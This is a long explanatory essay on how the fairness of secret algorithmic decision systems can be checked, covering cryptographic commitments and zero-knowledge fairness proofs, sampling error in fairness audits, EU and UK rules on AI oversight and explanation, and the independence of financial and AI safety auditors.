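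Samaha had suggested that one could defend broken windows policing as a clock. Because most people dislike disorder, tidier streets would be a benefit even if the policing did not reduce crime. Sampson objected that people perceive different amounts of disorder on the same streets. In Chicago, he and a colleague compared what residents said about litter, graffiti and public drinking with video recordings and observers' notes from the same neighbourhoods. White residents saw disorder as more of a problem than their black, Latino and Asian neighbours did. Residents of every group saw more of a problem where many black people or immigrants lived, however much disorder the researchers had recorded. The best predictor of what someone perceived was what residents had believed about the area years earlier.

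A policy of removing whatever looks disorderly therefore falls hardest on neighbourhoods with a bad reputation, and the extra police can confirm that reputation. Sampson thinks the policy may even be counterproductive, because he and other scholars believe immigration helped reduce crime in American cities.

Suspicion of AI could follow reputation in the same way. Suppose a city replaces a housing model that favoured long-established residents with one that treats newcomers equally. The established residents get fewer homes, and many conclude that the new model is biased. A law that required public confidence would let them veto the new model. This fear is realistic, given how many people in Higgins and Levy's survey would have kept a Muslim judge off a Muslim's case.

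The fair-minded observer offers some protection, because she would know that the old model favoured the established residents and would discount their disappointment. But judges decide what she would think, and they have prejudices and blind spots too. She is most useful for assessing the people around a model, because nobody needs technical knowledge to see the problem with an auditor who hopes to sell the agency another product.

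The objection is much weaker against a rule that outsiders must be able to check the system. If testers swap the surnames on 10,000 housing applications and the decisions stay the same, that result does not depend on how anyone feels about newcomers. People could still reject the result, but that would not stop the city from using the model. Owners would also gain less from just appearing fair, because a well-designed letter would not improve a test score.

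Prejudice can still influence which systems get tested. If a regulator investigates whichever systems attract the most complaints, organised and confident groups will steer its work, and people who don't know they have been wronged will be left out. Testing every high-stakes system on a fixed schedule, or whenever its error figures look lopsided, would reduce this problem. Somebody also has to choose the measure of fairness. The established residents might insist on one that the old housing model passes, and no test can show that they are wrong to prefer it. That disagreement is political, but if fairness has to be checkable, people at least have to argue about it openly.

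## Can a secret model be proved fair?

Someone who tests a housing model by swapping surnames needs access to it, and everyone else has to take the tester's word for the result. Cryptography can let an agency keep its model secret and still prove to anyone who wants to check that the model has a stated property. Researchers have made this work for small models. But the property has to be an exact mathematical statement, and people who want a model to be fair rarely have such a statement in mind.

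Kroll, Huey and colleagues brought the idea to lawyers in *Accountable Algorithms* (2017). They argued that publishing a system's source code is often neither necessary nor sufficient to show that the system is fair. Even experts often struggle to predict what code will do. If a model has learned its rule from data, the code may reveal only the method of learning. A person who has read the rule can still wonder whether officials applied it to her or singled her out.

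Kroll and colleagues proposed that agencies instead prove "procedural regularity", meaning that they fixed their rules in advance and applied them consistently in every case. This is only part of fairness. The Australian system that spread people's annual income evenly over the year could have passed this test, because it made the same mistake for everyone. Kroll and colleagues accepted that a regular procedure can still be bad policy, but thought the same tools could also prove some claims about discrimination.

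### Sealing the model

The simplest of these tools is a commitment, the digital version of a sealed envelope. The agency takes the file that contains its model, adds a long random number, and runs both through a hash function, a standard procedure that turns any file into a short string of characters. It publishes the string, perhaps in an official gazette, and keeps the file and the random number to itself. A sound commitment has two properties:

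- Hiding: nobody can learn anything about the model from the string. Without the random number, a fraudster could guess likely models, hash each one and look for a match.
- Binding: the agency cannot find a different model that produces the same string.

If a court later orders the agency to hand over the model, the court can recompute the string to check whether it has the right file. The timing of the commitment also matters. Kroll and colleagues imagine a corrupt tax authority that chooses its victims first and then writes a selection rule to catch them. This is much harder if the authority has to publish a commitment to its rule well before the tax returns arrive.

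Lotteries need an extra precaution because a dishonest official could run the draw several times and keep the result he preferred. The United States, for example, awards 50,000 residence visas a year partly by random draw. Kroll and colleagues propose that the agency commit to a random number beforehand, then combine it with numbers outside its control, such as one that each applicant writes on the form.

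A commitment alone proves little, because the agency may have sealed a discriminatory model or a meaningless file. The agency may also refuse to reveal what it sealed. A court could then assume the worst, but nobody would know what the file contained.

### Proving without showing

A zero-knowledge proof fills this gap. It proves cryptographically that a statement about secret data is true without revealing anything else about the data. A well-known classroom example uses two balls, one red and one green, and a colour-blind man who thinks they are identical. His friend wants to convince him that they differ without telling him which is which. He holds one in each hand, puts his hands behind his back, and either swaps the balls or doesn't. When he shows them again, she tells him whether he swapped them. They repeat this 20 times. If the balls were identical, she could only guess, and her chance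 of being right every time would be about one in a million. After 20 correct answers he has good reason to believe her, and he still doesn't know which ball is red.

The friend is the prover and the man is the verifier. Yadav, Roy Chowdhury and colleagues (2024), in *FairProof*, define the three properties that such a proof must have, which in plain words are:

- Completeness: if the statement is true and both sides follow the procedure, the verifier accepts it.
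- Soundness: if the statement is false, a prover who cheats in any way at all has only a negligible chance of getting the verifier to accept it.
- Zero knowledge: the verifier learns only that the statement is true, even if the verifier cheats.

For a model, the statement is about the calculation that produces a decision. This is a long series of additions and multiplications, along with some steps that are harder to prove, such as checking whether a number is above zero. Many systems turn the calculation into polynomials, which are expressions such as 3x² + 2x + 1. Two different polynomials whose highest power is d can agree at no more than d points. Suppose the agency has falsified a step, so that its polynomial differs from the correct one, and neither has a power above one million. If the verifier compares them at a point chosen at random from 2¹²⁸ possibilities, the chance that they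 agree there is less than 1 in 10³². One random check is therefore far less likely to miss cheating than 20 rounds with the balls.

To use this in the benefits case, the agency would publish one commitment to its model, one to the claimant's file and one to the decision. It would then prove that the sealed model, applied to the sealed file, gives the sealed decision. Anyone could check the proof. They could also compare the model commitments across claimants to confirm that the agency had used the same model for everybody.

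Kroll and colleagues suggest proving that a person's credit score would have been the same if her gender had been different. The agency could similarly prove that its model would have refused the claimant under any surname on a public list. That would settle her worry about her surname, but it wouldn't show that the refusal was correct.

Other researchers have proposed similar tools for more sensitive secrets. *Practical Accountability of Secret Processes* describes a system in which judges, police and companies publish commitments to surveillance actions and prove that their behaviour is consistent. In tests, the method was efficient enough for the whole US federal judiciary. *Public Accountability vs. Secret Laws* addresses cases where even the rules officials must follow are secret.

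### Proofs about one person

Most of this work checks whether someone did a calculation as promised. Xing, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Zero-Knowledge Proof-based Verifiable Decentralized Machine Learning in Communication Network*, count more than 50 schemes for proving that someone trained or ran a model correctly. Far fewer schemes prove anything about fairness, and their definitions of fairness differ.

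FairProof gives each customer a personal certificate based on a version of individual fairness, the principle that similar people should get the same decision. The certificate is a distance, ε. For a loan applicant, the decision would stay the same whatever her sex, as long as her other details stayed within ε of their actual values, so a larger ε is a stronger guarantee.

A neural network of this type divides all possible applicants into regions and applies a linear formula within each one. To find ε, the lender runs an algorithm that searches these regions, moving outward from the applicant's own, for the nearest boundary where the decision would change. The algorithm repeats the search for each value of the protected attributes and keeps the smallest distance. Proving exact distances takes a lot of computation, so the lender reports a figure that may be too low but never too high.

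On a German credit dataset, Yadav and colleagues took an average of 1.17 minutes to produce each certificate, which was only 43.5 kilobytes. But their networks were tiny. One that later researchers used for comparison had about 130 parameters (the numbers a model adjusts during training). The number of regions grows exponentially with the number of neurons, so the method soon becomes impractical as networks grow.

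A good certificate can also miss indirect discrimination. If a lender's model gives part-time workers lower scores and most part-time workers are women, changing only an applicant's sex would not change her result. Every applicant could have a large ε while the model refused far more women than men.

A newer system, PANDA, handles much larger networks. *Certified but Private* (Zhong, Merbaum and colleagues, 2026) reports using it on networks with more than 2.9 million parameters, producing a proof in five minutes that took ten seconds to check. These timings are for proofs of robustness, meaning that small changes to one input don't alter the decision. The model's owner finds straight lines that lie above and below each curved function in the network, and proves only that the lines are in the right place. The owner then uses the lines to calculate limits on how much the output can change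 when the input changes slightly. PANDA was also designed to prove fairness, and FairProof's certificates rest on the same kind of calculation.

### Proofs about groups

Regulators often care more about whether a model approves one group less often than another. Franzese, Shamsabadi and Haddadi (2024), in *OATH*, designed a scheme that can check this on a company's real decisions:

1. The company commits to its model. It proves that, on data it has chosen, the gap between two groups' approval rates is below a public limit.
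2. Each customer receives a signed decision and sends the auditor a commitment to her data and the decision. The auditor cannot read either.
3. Later, the company proves to the auditor that the gap was below the limit across all its real decisions. For a random sample of them, it also proves that the decision came from the committed model and that nobody has altered the record.

To hide one percentage point of the gap, the company would have to falsify at least 0.5% of the records in one of the groups. In general, if it misstates the gap by ε and the auditor samples ν records from each group, its chance of escaping is at most

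(1 − ε/2)^ν

With 3,800 records from each group and ε = 0.01, this is 0.995³⁸⁰⁰, or about 5 in a billion. With ε = 0.0025, it is just under 1%. As in an election audit, the sample does not need to grow with the number of people.

A customer waited about 0.23 seconds for a decision, and auditing a simple scoring model took about 83 minutes on a laptop. Franzese and colleagues estimated that a network with 42.5 million parameters would need about 115 days of computing in total for a million decisions. They assume that the company, the auditor and the customers do not collude, and that nobody creates fake customers.

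Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *FAIRZK*, avoid most of this work by not running the model on any cases. They calculate a fairness score from the model's parameters and a few statistics about the population. For logistic regression, a simple scoring model, the formula is

score = ¼ |w · δ| + ½ |w| · Δ

w lists the weight the model gives to each feature, such as income or age. δ lists the differences between the two groups' averages, and Δ lists the largest distance between anyone and their own group's average. The dot means multiplying the matching entries and adding the results. The gap between the groups cannot be larger than the score.

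That guarantee is weaker than it sounds. Suppose a model uses one feature with a weight of 2, the groups' averages differ by 0.1, and someone is 1.5 away from their group's average. The score is 0.05 + 1.5 = 1.55, and nearly all of it comes from differences between individuals rather than between groups. A gap in approval rates can never exceed 1 (100 percentage points), so proving that it is below 1.55 rules out nothing.

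Every score Zhang and colleagues report in their main tests is above 1, and some scores for neural networks are above 1,000. They acknowledge the problem and suggest using the scores to compare models of the same design, since fairer models tended to score lower. But the relationship is loose. In one pair of networks, the gap fell from 9.5 points to 0.7, while the score fell only from 57.0 to 54.8.

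Their speed is still impressive. For a network with 47.3 million parameters, they produced a proof in 343 seconds on a single core of a laptop. The proof took up more than a gigabyte and took 16 seconds to check. But they proved only that they had calculated the score correctly, which falls well short of proving that a network of that size is fair.

| Scheme | What the owner proves | Largest network | Time to produce the proof |
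|---|---|---|---|
| Yadav and colleagues | One person's decision does not depend on protected attributes | About 130 parameters | About 4 minutes per person |
| Zhong and colleagues | Small changes to one input do not alter the decision | 2.9 million | 5 minutes |
| Franzese and colleagues | The approval gap is below a limit on real decisions | 42.5 million (estimate) | 115 days per million decisions (estimate) |
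| Zhang and colleagues | The owner calculated the fairness score correctly | 47.3 million | 343 seconds |

All of these networks are small compared with the models behind chatbots. Kimi K2, a language model that Moonshot AI released in 2025, has about a trillion parameters, roughly 20,000 times as many as the largest network in the table. Zhang and colleagues cite a scheme that can prove one run of a 13-billion-parameter language model in 15 minutes using graphics processors. Franzese and colleagues sampled 7,600 decisions. Proving that many runs one after another with this scheme would take 79 days.

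A benefits agency may not need such a large model. Decision trees, which sort cases with a series of yes-or-no questions, are often enough to score a claim. *ZKBoost* (2026) describes a way to prove that a secret model made of many such trees came from a particular sealed dataset. This would stop an agency from lying about how it trained its model, but the dataset could still be full of unfair decisions.

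### A gap of three points

Suppose the benefits agency commits to its model and runs it on 500 test cases from group A and 500 from group B. The model approves 300 people in group A and 285 in group B. The law allows a gap of up to 5 percentage points.

For each case, the agency proves that the decision came from the committed model, and adds each approval to a hidden count for the person's group. At the end it proves that

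|300/500 − 285/500| = 0.03 ≤ 0.05

The verifier learns that the gap is within the limit, but not its size (3 points) or the counts behind it (300 and 285). If the cryptography is sound, there is no serious doubt about the result for these 1,000 cases.

There is plenty of doubt about everyone else. If the test cases are a random sample of claimants, the standard error of the gap is

√(0.60 × 0.40/500 + 0.57 × 0.43/500) ≈ 0.031

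The 95% confidence interval is therefore 3 points plus or minus about 6, or roughly −3 to +9. The real gap among all claimants could easily be above the legal limit, or the model could slightly favour group B. A model with a real gap of 7 points would pass a test of this size about one time in four.

At the same approval rates, the agency would need about 4,700 cases from each group to bring the top of the interval below 5 points. A sensible rule would therefore set a minimum sample size as well as a maximum gap, or require the agency to prove that the whole interval is within the limit.

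### What the proof leaves open

Even a very large sample would not show that the agency had measured the right thing. Suppose the law entitles exactly 300 of the 500 people in group A to the benefit, and the model approves all of them. In group B, the law entitles 350 people, and the model approves 285 of them and nobody else. The gap in approvals is still 3 points and the proof is still valid, but the model has refused nearly one in five of the entitled people in group B and none in group A. The agency could expose this by proving equalized odds instead, but it would need to know who in the test data was entitled, and somebody would have to decide those cases independently.

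The same feature can also make a model pass one of these schemes and fail another. Franzese and colleagues narrow the gap between groups by giving each group its own pass mark. If men need 60 points and women need 55, a man with 57 is refused a loan that he would have got as a woman. The approval rates may match, but the decision to refuse him is unfair by FairProof's definition. US law forbids different pass marks by race or sex in employment tests, so an employer could use an illegal method to meet one standard of fairness and then prove that it had met it.

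The choice of test data matters just as much. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) found that a model that passes on a known set of test cases may behave differently on new ones, and that six of nine published schemes were at least partly exposed to this problem. The paper's remedy is to test on fresh data independent of the model and its training. An agency should therefore have to commit to its model before it sees the test cases, and someone else should choose them.

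A proof about a committed model doesn't show that the agency uses that model. Claimants need some link between the commitment and their own decisions, such as the sampling that Franzese and colleagues propose. Most zero-knowledge systems also work with whole numbers, so the owner has to round the model's parameters, and the rounded version may decide a borderline case differently. If a staff member makes the final decision, the proof covers only the model's advice. It also can't correct an income that someone typed wrongly into a file.

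Models also change, and once the agency retrains its model, the old proof no longer applies. Kroll and colleagues describe a precedent in US elections, where officials often used uncertified updates to voting software because they wanted new features or bug fixes. The agency will be similarly tempted to skip a new proof whenever it is slow or expensive. Even if the model stays the same, the claimants may change, for example if a recession brings in people quite unlike those in the test data.

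The proofs also depend on their cryptography. Zhong and colleagues define soundness only against a prover with limited computing power, so a dishonest agency might be able to forge a proof if someone found a fast enough way to break the underlying mathematics. FairProof uses a software library based on elliptic curves, which a large enough quantum computer could break. The group-fairness schemes above build their commitments from hash functions and error-correcting codes, which are less vulnerable to quantum computers.

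### Why theorems are easier to check

Mathematics offers a more encouraging example of checking work that nobody can follow in full. According to the four-colour theorem, four colours are enough to colour any map so that no two neighbouring regions match. Mathematicians first proved it in 1976 with a computer, which worked through too many cases for anyone to check by hand. Kroll and colleagues point to a later proof, written with the program Coq, that a computer can check step by step.

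Outsiders can't inspect the models that did this, but they don't need to, because anyone with a computer can run Lean's checker on OpenAI's proof. The checker accepts a proof only if every step follows from earlier ones under fixed rules, whoever or whatever wrote it. This check is routine even though the argument was extremely hard to find. The fairness schemes rely on the same difference when a model's owner searches for an answer privately and proves only that the answer is right.

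Proving a model fair differs from proving the four-colour theorem because there is no agreed definition of fairness. Mathematicians had agreed on what the theorem said long before anyone proved it. They still had to make sure that the statement in Coq meant the same thing, because Coq will accept a valid proof of the wrong statement. But the definitions are short, and experts rarely disagree about them. If an agency picks its own definition of fairness, it can pick one that its model already meets.

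For the theorem, a map is also just a list of which regions touch, but a claimant is more than her file. To prove that a model treats similar people alike, someone must first put a number on how similar two people are. That means deciding, for example, whether two years out of work because of illness should count the same as two years out of work by choice, which no calculation can settle.

Some claims about fairness are close to theorems. For example, "The model does not use surnames" is a precise statement about the model alone, and it can be proved without test data. A proof would reassure the claimant on that point, but the model could still use her postcode to much the same effect. Anyone drafting a statement broad enough to rule out every such substitute would again face the argument about which differences between people are relevant.

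A published proof of a theorem also shows how the argument works, so other mathematicians can simplify it or build on it. A zero-knowledge proof is designed to hide that information, so a researcher who suspects that the agency chose a poor measure of fairness has to ask for another proof, and the agency can refuse.

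## What do current rules for AI oversight demand?

The law determines whether an agency can refuse to prove anything more about its secret model. Some current rules require a system to be fair. Others allow an authority to inspect it or entitle the affected person to an explanation, and a few let the public see some of the evidence. Even fewer rules cover the people who check these systems, although financial auditors have had to look independent for decades.

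### Being fair and looking for bias

Laws against discrimination apply to decisions made with software, as the Apple Card investigation showed. They forbid unfair treatment, but an organisation usually doesn't have to show that it complied until somebody complains or investigates.

British public bodies have a further duty under the Equality Act 2010 to consider how to eliminate discrimination in their work. In R (Bridges) v South Wales Police (2020), the Court of Appeal held that the police had breached this duty by using facial recognition software without finding out whether it was biased by race or sex. There was no clear evidence that it was. The manufacturer had kept its training data confidential, which the court found understandable, but the police still had to satisfy themselves that the software wasn't biased. A British benefits agency therefore can't just take its supplier's word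 that a system is unbiased. But it doesn't have to satisfy the claimant, who may never hear about the check.

The EU's AI Act of 2024 is more detailed, and puts duties on both the companies that develop "high-risk" systems (providers) and the organisations that use them (deployers). Annex III lists the high-risk uses, which include deciding who qualifies for public benefits, scoring people's creditworthiness, screening job applicants and helping judges apply the law. A provider must look for biases in its data that could lead to unlawful discrimination, and try to correct them. It must also tell deployers how accurate the system is and design it so that people can oversee it. But the Act doesn't limit how much results may differ between groups or specify a measure of fairness, such as demographic parity or equalized odds, so a provider could look for bias conscientiously and still sell a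 system that many people think is unfair.

These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. The month before, the EU postponed them in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), on the grounds that technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The main dates are now:

| Rule | Date |
|---|---|
| Commission may evaluate general-purpose models | 2 August 2026 |
| Duties for the uses in Annex III, such as benefits and credit | 2 December 2027 |
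| Duties for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
| Deadline for older high-risk systems meant for public authorities | 2 August 2030 |

A private company's system already on the market when the duties begin is exempt until its design changes significantly. If the invented benefits agency were in the EU and launched its model in November 2027, it could have until August 2030 to comply. This gives suppliers and agencies a reason to launch early and then avoid changing the design, even if they learn how to improve it.

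The same regulation makes it easier to look for bias. Testing whether a model treats ethnic groups equally requires knowing people's ethnicity, and data protection law restricts the use of such information. Providers of high-risk systems could already use it for bias checks where no other data would do. Deployers now have permission too, as do providers of other systems, but the new permission does not oblige them to check anything. They also may not give other parties access to the sensitive data. That protects claimants' privacy but could make it hard for an outside tester to repeat the check.

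### What inspectors can demand

The European Commission oversees general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, through its AI Office. The office's power to evaluate them dates from 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 92*. It can use this power when a company's documents are not enough to show whether the company complies, or to investigate risks that could affect the EU as a whole. The European Commission's *Article 92* lets the Commission request access to the model, including its source code, and appoint independent experts to evaluate it. A company that refuses access risks a fine.

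The AI Office also has stronger powers over products that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and over AI inside the largest online platforms and search engines. Its officials may enter a company's premises in the EU, copy records and question staff. They may also bring in outside auditors and order the company to give access to its AI system and explain it. A company that obstructs them faces penalties of up to 5% of its average daily turnover for each day it does not comply.

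The AI Office must publish its decisions in these cases, including the company's name and any penalty. As the regulation is worded, this includes decisions to close a case because the Office found no breach. Such a notice could publicly clear an innocent company, as the New York regulator's report did for Goldman Sachs. But the Office must protect confidential information, so readers may learn the result without seeing much of the evidence.

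A benefits agency that built its own model would normally answer to a national authority. Bodies that enforce equality law can get documents about the model through that authority, which may have to ask the agency for them. So the law gives several officials access to information about a secret system, but the claimant still has to trust those officials.

### Explanations and trade secrets

Rules about explanations give the claimant a better chance of learning something. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain fully automated decisions about them. The EU's Court of Justice decided what this means in Dun & Bradstreet Austria (C-203/22) on 27 February 2025.

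A mobile phone operator refused a customer, whom the court calls CK, a contract costing €10 a month because an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet found that CK could not afford it. CK asked how the check worked, and Dun & Bradstreet objected that answering would reveal trade secrets.

The court held that a company must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied to the person's data to reach the result. Handing over a complex formula or describing every step of the calculation isn't enough, because most people could not follow either. Telling CK how much different personal data would have changed the result might be enough. The almost empty sentence about applicable regulations in Henning and Langenbach's letters would clearly fail this test, while their letter telling a mother that she could have had a place further away comes closer.

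The court ruled that a company that thinks an explanation would reveal a trade secret must give the disputed information to a data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the company's interest against the customer's. Austrian law had generally denied people access when it would endanger a trade secret, but the court held that a country can't decide the outcome in advance like this. The ruling fits Cofone and Strandburg's view that whoever benefits from secrecy should not judge whether it is necessary. It also lets someone independent compare the explanation with the real method, which CK could not do alone.

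This right covers only decisions based solely on automated processing. In an earlier case about the German credit bureau SCHUFA, the court held that producing a credit score can itself be such a decision if a lender relies heavily on the score. An agency whose officials seriously consider each case would probably still fall outside the rule.

Article 86 of the AI Act also covers decisions in which a human took part. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 86 Right to Explanation of Individual Decision-Making* explains that it applies when a deployer uses the output of a system listed in Annex III as the basis for a decision with legal or similarly significant effects. Someone who thinks the decision has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights can demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI's role and of the main elements of the decision. The law firm Steptoe's *EU AI Act Decoded* lists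 exceptions, such as safety components in water and electricity supply, and cases where other EU or national laws restrict the right.

The start date of this right is unclear. The European Union did not include Article 86 among the provisions it postponed, so formally the right has existed since 2 August 2026. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the article that classifies systems as high-risk won't apply until December 2027. A company that received a request today could argue that it has no high-risk systems yet. Someone could reply that Annex III already lists the high-risk uses, and a court may have to decide between the two readings.

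The consumer organisation BEUC, which campaigned for Article 86, wants explanations that let people challenge decisions effectively. In *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), it complains that people who face an obscure algorithm cannot tell why it decided against them or whether it was fair. An explanation is better at showing why a decision was made than whether it was fair, because an account of one refusal can't show how the model treats different groups.

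### What the public can see

The AI Act requires providers to register most high-risk systems in a public database, and public authorities to register their use of them. The entries for policing and migration are not public. A provider that decides its Annex III system poses no significant risk avoids the high-risk duties but must still register the system. In its 2026 regulation, the EU called this registration crucial for "public accountability".

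The same regulation dropped the requirement to include a short summary of the provider's grounds. Outsiders will still be able to see which exemption a provider has claimed, but not why it thinks the exemption applies. If a provider claims an exemption for its recruitment tool, for example, a rejected applicant will not see the reasoning, although national authorities can ask for the full assessment.

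In Britain, the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard requires central government departments to publish records of algorithmic tools that significantly influence decisions affecting the public or that interact with the public directly. It became mandatory in 2024 through government policy, not an act of parliament. A record describes what the tool is for, who supplied it, what data it uses, how staff use its output and what risks the department has identified.

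The refused claimant could have learned from such a record that the agency used a model, and perhaps that surnames were not among its inputs. Journalists and researchers can use the records to decide what to ask next. But departments write the records themselves, can leave out sensitive details, and don't have to get anyone independent to test the tool, so what they disclose may not have been verified.

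Sargeant identified 45 AI tools in use or in development for civil, family and administrative justice, mainly in England and Wales, but found publicly available evaluations of only 7. The tools belong to courts, government departments, advice services and private companies. Many claims about how well they perform remain unverified, according to St John's College's *AI rollout in UK justice system is outpacing scrutiny, new report warns*.

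The figure includes tools that nobody has launched yet, and the owners of the other 38 may have tested them without publishing the results. But a public evaluation isn't necessarily independent, and the published work is mostly about things like staff satisfaction and time saved. Sargeant found that none of it examines whether human oversight of these tools works in practice. Many of the tools also run on commercial models that change often, so an evaluation from last year may describe a different system.

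Publishing the missing evaluations would help, but the tool's owner or seller would have written many of them. Sargeant warns that such evaluations "cannot easily escape actual or perceived bias". A public evaluation will persuade readers only if they have reason to trust the evaluator.

### Independent in fact and in appearance

Financial auditors have long faced this problem. Investors can't inspect a company's books, so they rely on an accounting firm that the company pays to inspect them. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the stock market, requires these auditors to be independent "both in fact and in appearance". A checker is independent in appearance if it has no ties that would make a reasonable outsider doubt the check.

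Rule 2-01 of the SEC's Regulation S-X makes this a legal test. An auditor fails if it is not in fact capable of "objective and impartial judgment", or if a reasonable investor who knew all the relevant facts would conclude that it is not. This investor is a close relative of the fair-minded observer, and like her is well informed and imaginary. The SEC considers four things in particular:

- whether the auditor and the company have a mutual or conflicting interest
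- whether the auditor would be checking its own work
- whether the auditor would be acting as the company's manager or employee
- whether the auditor would be acting as the company's advocate

More specific rules bar auditors from owning shares in a client or charging a fee that depends on the result. The partner in charge of an audit must hand over to someone else after five years.

When the SEC revised the rule in 2000, it said it required independence both to improve audits, by keeping outside influences from affecting auditors' judgement, and to promote investors' confidence in company accounts. Judges give much the same reasons for disqualifying colleagues who look biased.

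The US Supreme Court had put the second reason more strongly in United States v. Arthur Young & Co. (1984). The tax authorities wanted an auditor's working papers about an oil company, and the auditor argued that the papers should be confidential, like a lawyer's. The court rejected this argument because a lawyer is the client's advocate, whereas an auditor is a "public watchdog". Chief Justice Burger wrote that accurate accounts are not enough, since "the public must also perceive them as being accurate".

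The collapse of the energy company Enron in 2001 showed how much these rules had left out. In 2000 its auditor, Arthur Andersen, earned about $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other work. The Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002 banned auditors from selling many other services to the companies they audit. It also made a committee of independent directors, rather than managers, responsible for hiring and paying the auditor.

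As with judges, an auditor's ties can look worse than they are. *Do Non-Audit Service Fees Impair Auditor Independence?* (DeFond, Raghunandan and Subramanyam, 2002) found no evidence that auditors that sold more non-audit services to struggling clients were less willing to warn investors that those clients might fail. Fear of lawsuits and of losing their reputation may have kept the auditors honest.

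There is stronger evidence that it matters who chooses and pays the checker. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories hired their own auditors to measure pollution. Auditors under this system tended to report emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. For a random group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had some of their readings repeated. These auditors gave far fewer false passes, and the factories then cut their pollution. Because these changes were made together, we can't tell how much of the improvement came from the payment and how much from the repeated readings.

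### Auditors for six AI companies

In September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed a voluntary accord with President Trump that covers internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The six companies are about to hire their own auditors. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, stressed the need to build public confidence that the technology works as intended, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

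The companies set dates at a White House meeting on 3 December. By 31 December 2026, each is to have an internal team monitoring the safety of its models and an outside auditor. Minimum standards for internal controls are to follow by 31 January 2027, and each company will "aim" to have an independent board committee review its compliance by the same date. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

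Reports of these commitments mention no test of independence, no limit on other business between a company and its auditor, and no duty to publish what the auditor finds. They don't mention payment either, but a company that hires an auditor normally pays it. The terms look thin beside those for other checkers:

| Checker | Who chooses | Who pays | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auditor of a listed US company's accounts | Independent directors | The company | The auditor's opinion and fees |
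| Auditor under the accord | The company | Presumably the company | No reported commitment |
| Expert evaluating a model for the European Commission | The Commission | Presumably the Commission | Article 92 requires no publication |

The SEC's rule covers audits of financial accounts, so it wouldn't stop an AI company from choosing a safety auditor with close ties to it. The accounting firm PwC, for example, agreed in 2024 to resell OpenAI's chatbot to businesses. If OpenAI hired PwC to audit its models, the reasonable investor would notice that the auditor earned money from selling the product it was checking. Even if PwC's engineers did an excellent job, an outsider would have no way of telling.

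The financial rules might be too strict to apply in full for now. Few people know how to test the most advanced models, and many of those who do have worked for one of the developers or taken money from them. A rule that excluded them all could leave nobody competent to do the audit. Some conditions would exclude far fewer people, such as banning fees that depend on the result, having independent directors choose the auditor, and publishing the auditor's other business with the company.

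The auditors also need standards to audit against. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report, quotes the White House as saying that the controls will help "ensure models do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". The standards for these controls are internal, which suggests that each company may write its own. An auditor could then truthfully report that a company had met its standards even if they were too low. Because the accord concerns safety, a clean report would not show a benefits claimant whether a model treats people fairly.

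### Evaluators inside the company

The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from some members of the US Congress, would give the job to government evaluators placed inside AI companies, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). It has one Republican backer, and most of its measures would take 18 months to start, so companies will probably have had auditors under the accord for some time before any government evaluator arrives.

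A government evaluator would not be paid by the company, so it could report something unwelcome without losing a contract. An evaluator who works on the premises may also notice things a visiting auditor would miss, such as a test that staff quietly dropped. They might also see a model while the company is still training it, when faults are easier to correct.

Overseers who work inside a company every day can come to defer to it. Bank regulators in the United States have long kept examiners inside the largest banks. After the 2008 financial crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor, to find out why its supervisors had missed so much. His 2009 report described examiners who deferred to the banks and were reluctant to speak up, and one employee told him that this deference had set in within weeks of starting the job. The US nuclear regulator, which stations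 inspectors at power plants, limits how long each may stay at one plant so that they remain independent. AI evaluators could rotate in the same way, and banning them from joining the company soon afterwards would address another obvious reason to doubt their independence.

The government isn't neutral either. It buys AI from some of these companies and wants them to stay ahead of Chinese rivals, so a sceptical citizen may suspect it of overlooking a fault. Evaluators placed inside a company would see more of its work, but the public would learn more only if the law also required the evaluators to publish their findings.

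## Would a verified but secret model meet these standards?

Publishing an evaluator's findings helps only if people believe the evaluator. A benefits agency could also publish a cryptographic proof while keeping its model secret.

Suppose the agency's model selects claims for investigation, and the agency has sealed a copy of it with a published commitment. An independent auditor draws claims at random, and investigators examine all of them, whether or not the model would have selected them. The auditor then keeps 5,000 claims found to be honest from each of two ethnic groups. The model would have flagged 200 of these claims in group A and 210 in group B, so its false alarm rates are 4.0% and 4.2%. Allowing for sampling error, the gap across all honest claims (B minus A) is probably between −0.6 and +1.0 percentage points.

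The agency proves that this whole range lies within 1 point either way, without revealing the rates. The auditor confirms the result. Anyone the model flags can appeal to an official, who can stop the investigation.

No court or regulator has ruled on a system like this, so the conclusions below are analysis and not settled law. Only one of the five standards, the EU right to explanation, was written to address automated decisions.

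### The informed observer and the ordinary citizen

The fair-minded observer knows the relevant facts, and courts have assumed that she knows a great deal. According to Higgins and Levy, judges have assumed that she understands case management, security for costs and the law of passing off (presenting goods as someone else's), and even that she knows facts nobody had made public. She could surely take account of a sound proof. In the Porter case, Lord Hope gave no weight to the auditor's denials of bias, but a proof doesn't depend on the agency's word in the same way.

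The observer would also know that the proof compares only two ethnic groups, and that the model might still flag disabled people in both too often. The agency saves money when an investigation ends a claim, so it has a motive to flag too many people of every background, which equal false alarm rates would not reveal. She would probably dismiss suspicions of ethnic bias in false alarms, but she could reasonably doubt that the agency is neutral where its own budget is concerned, especially if the official who hears appeals reports to the same managers.

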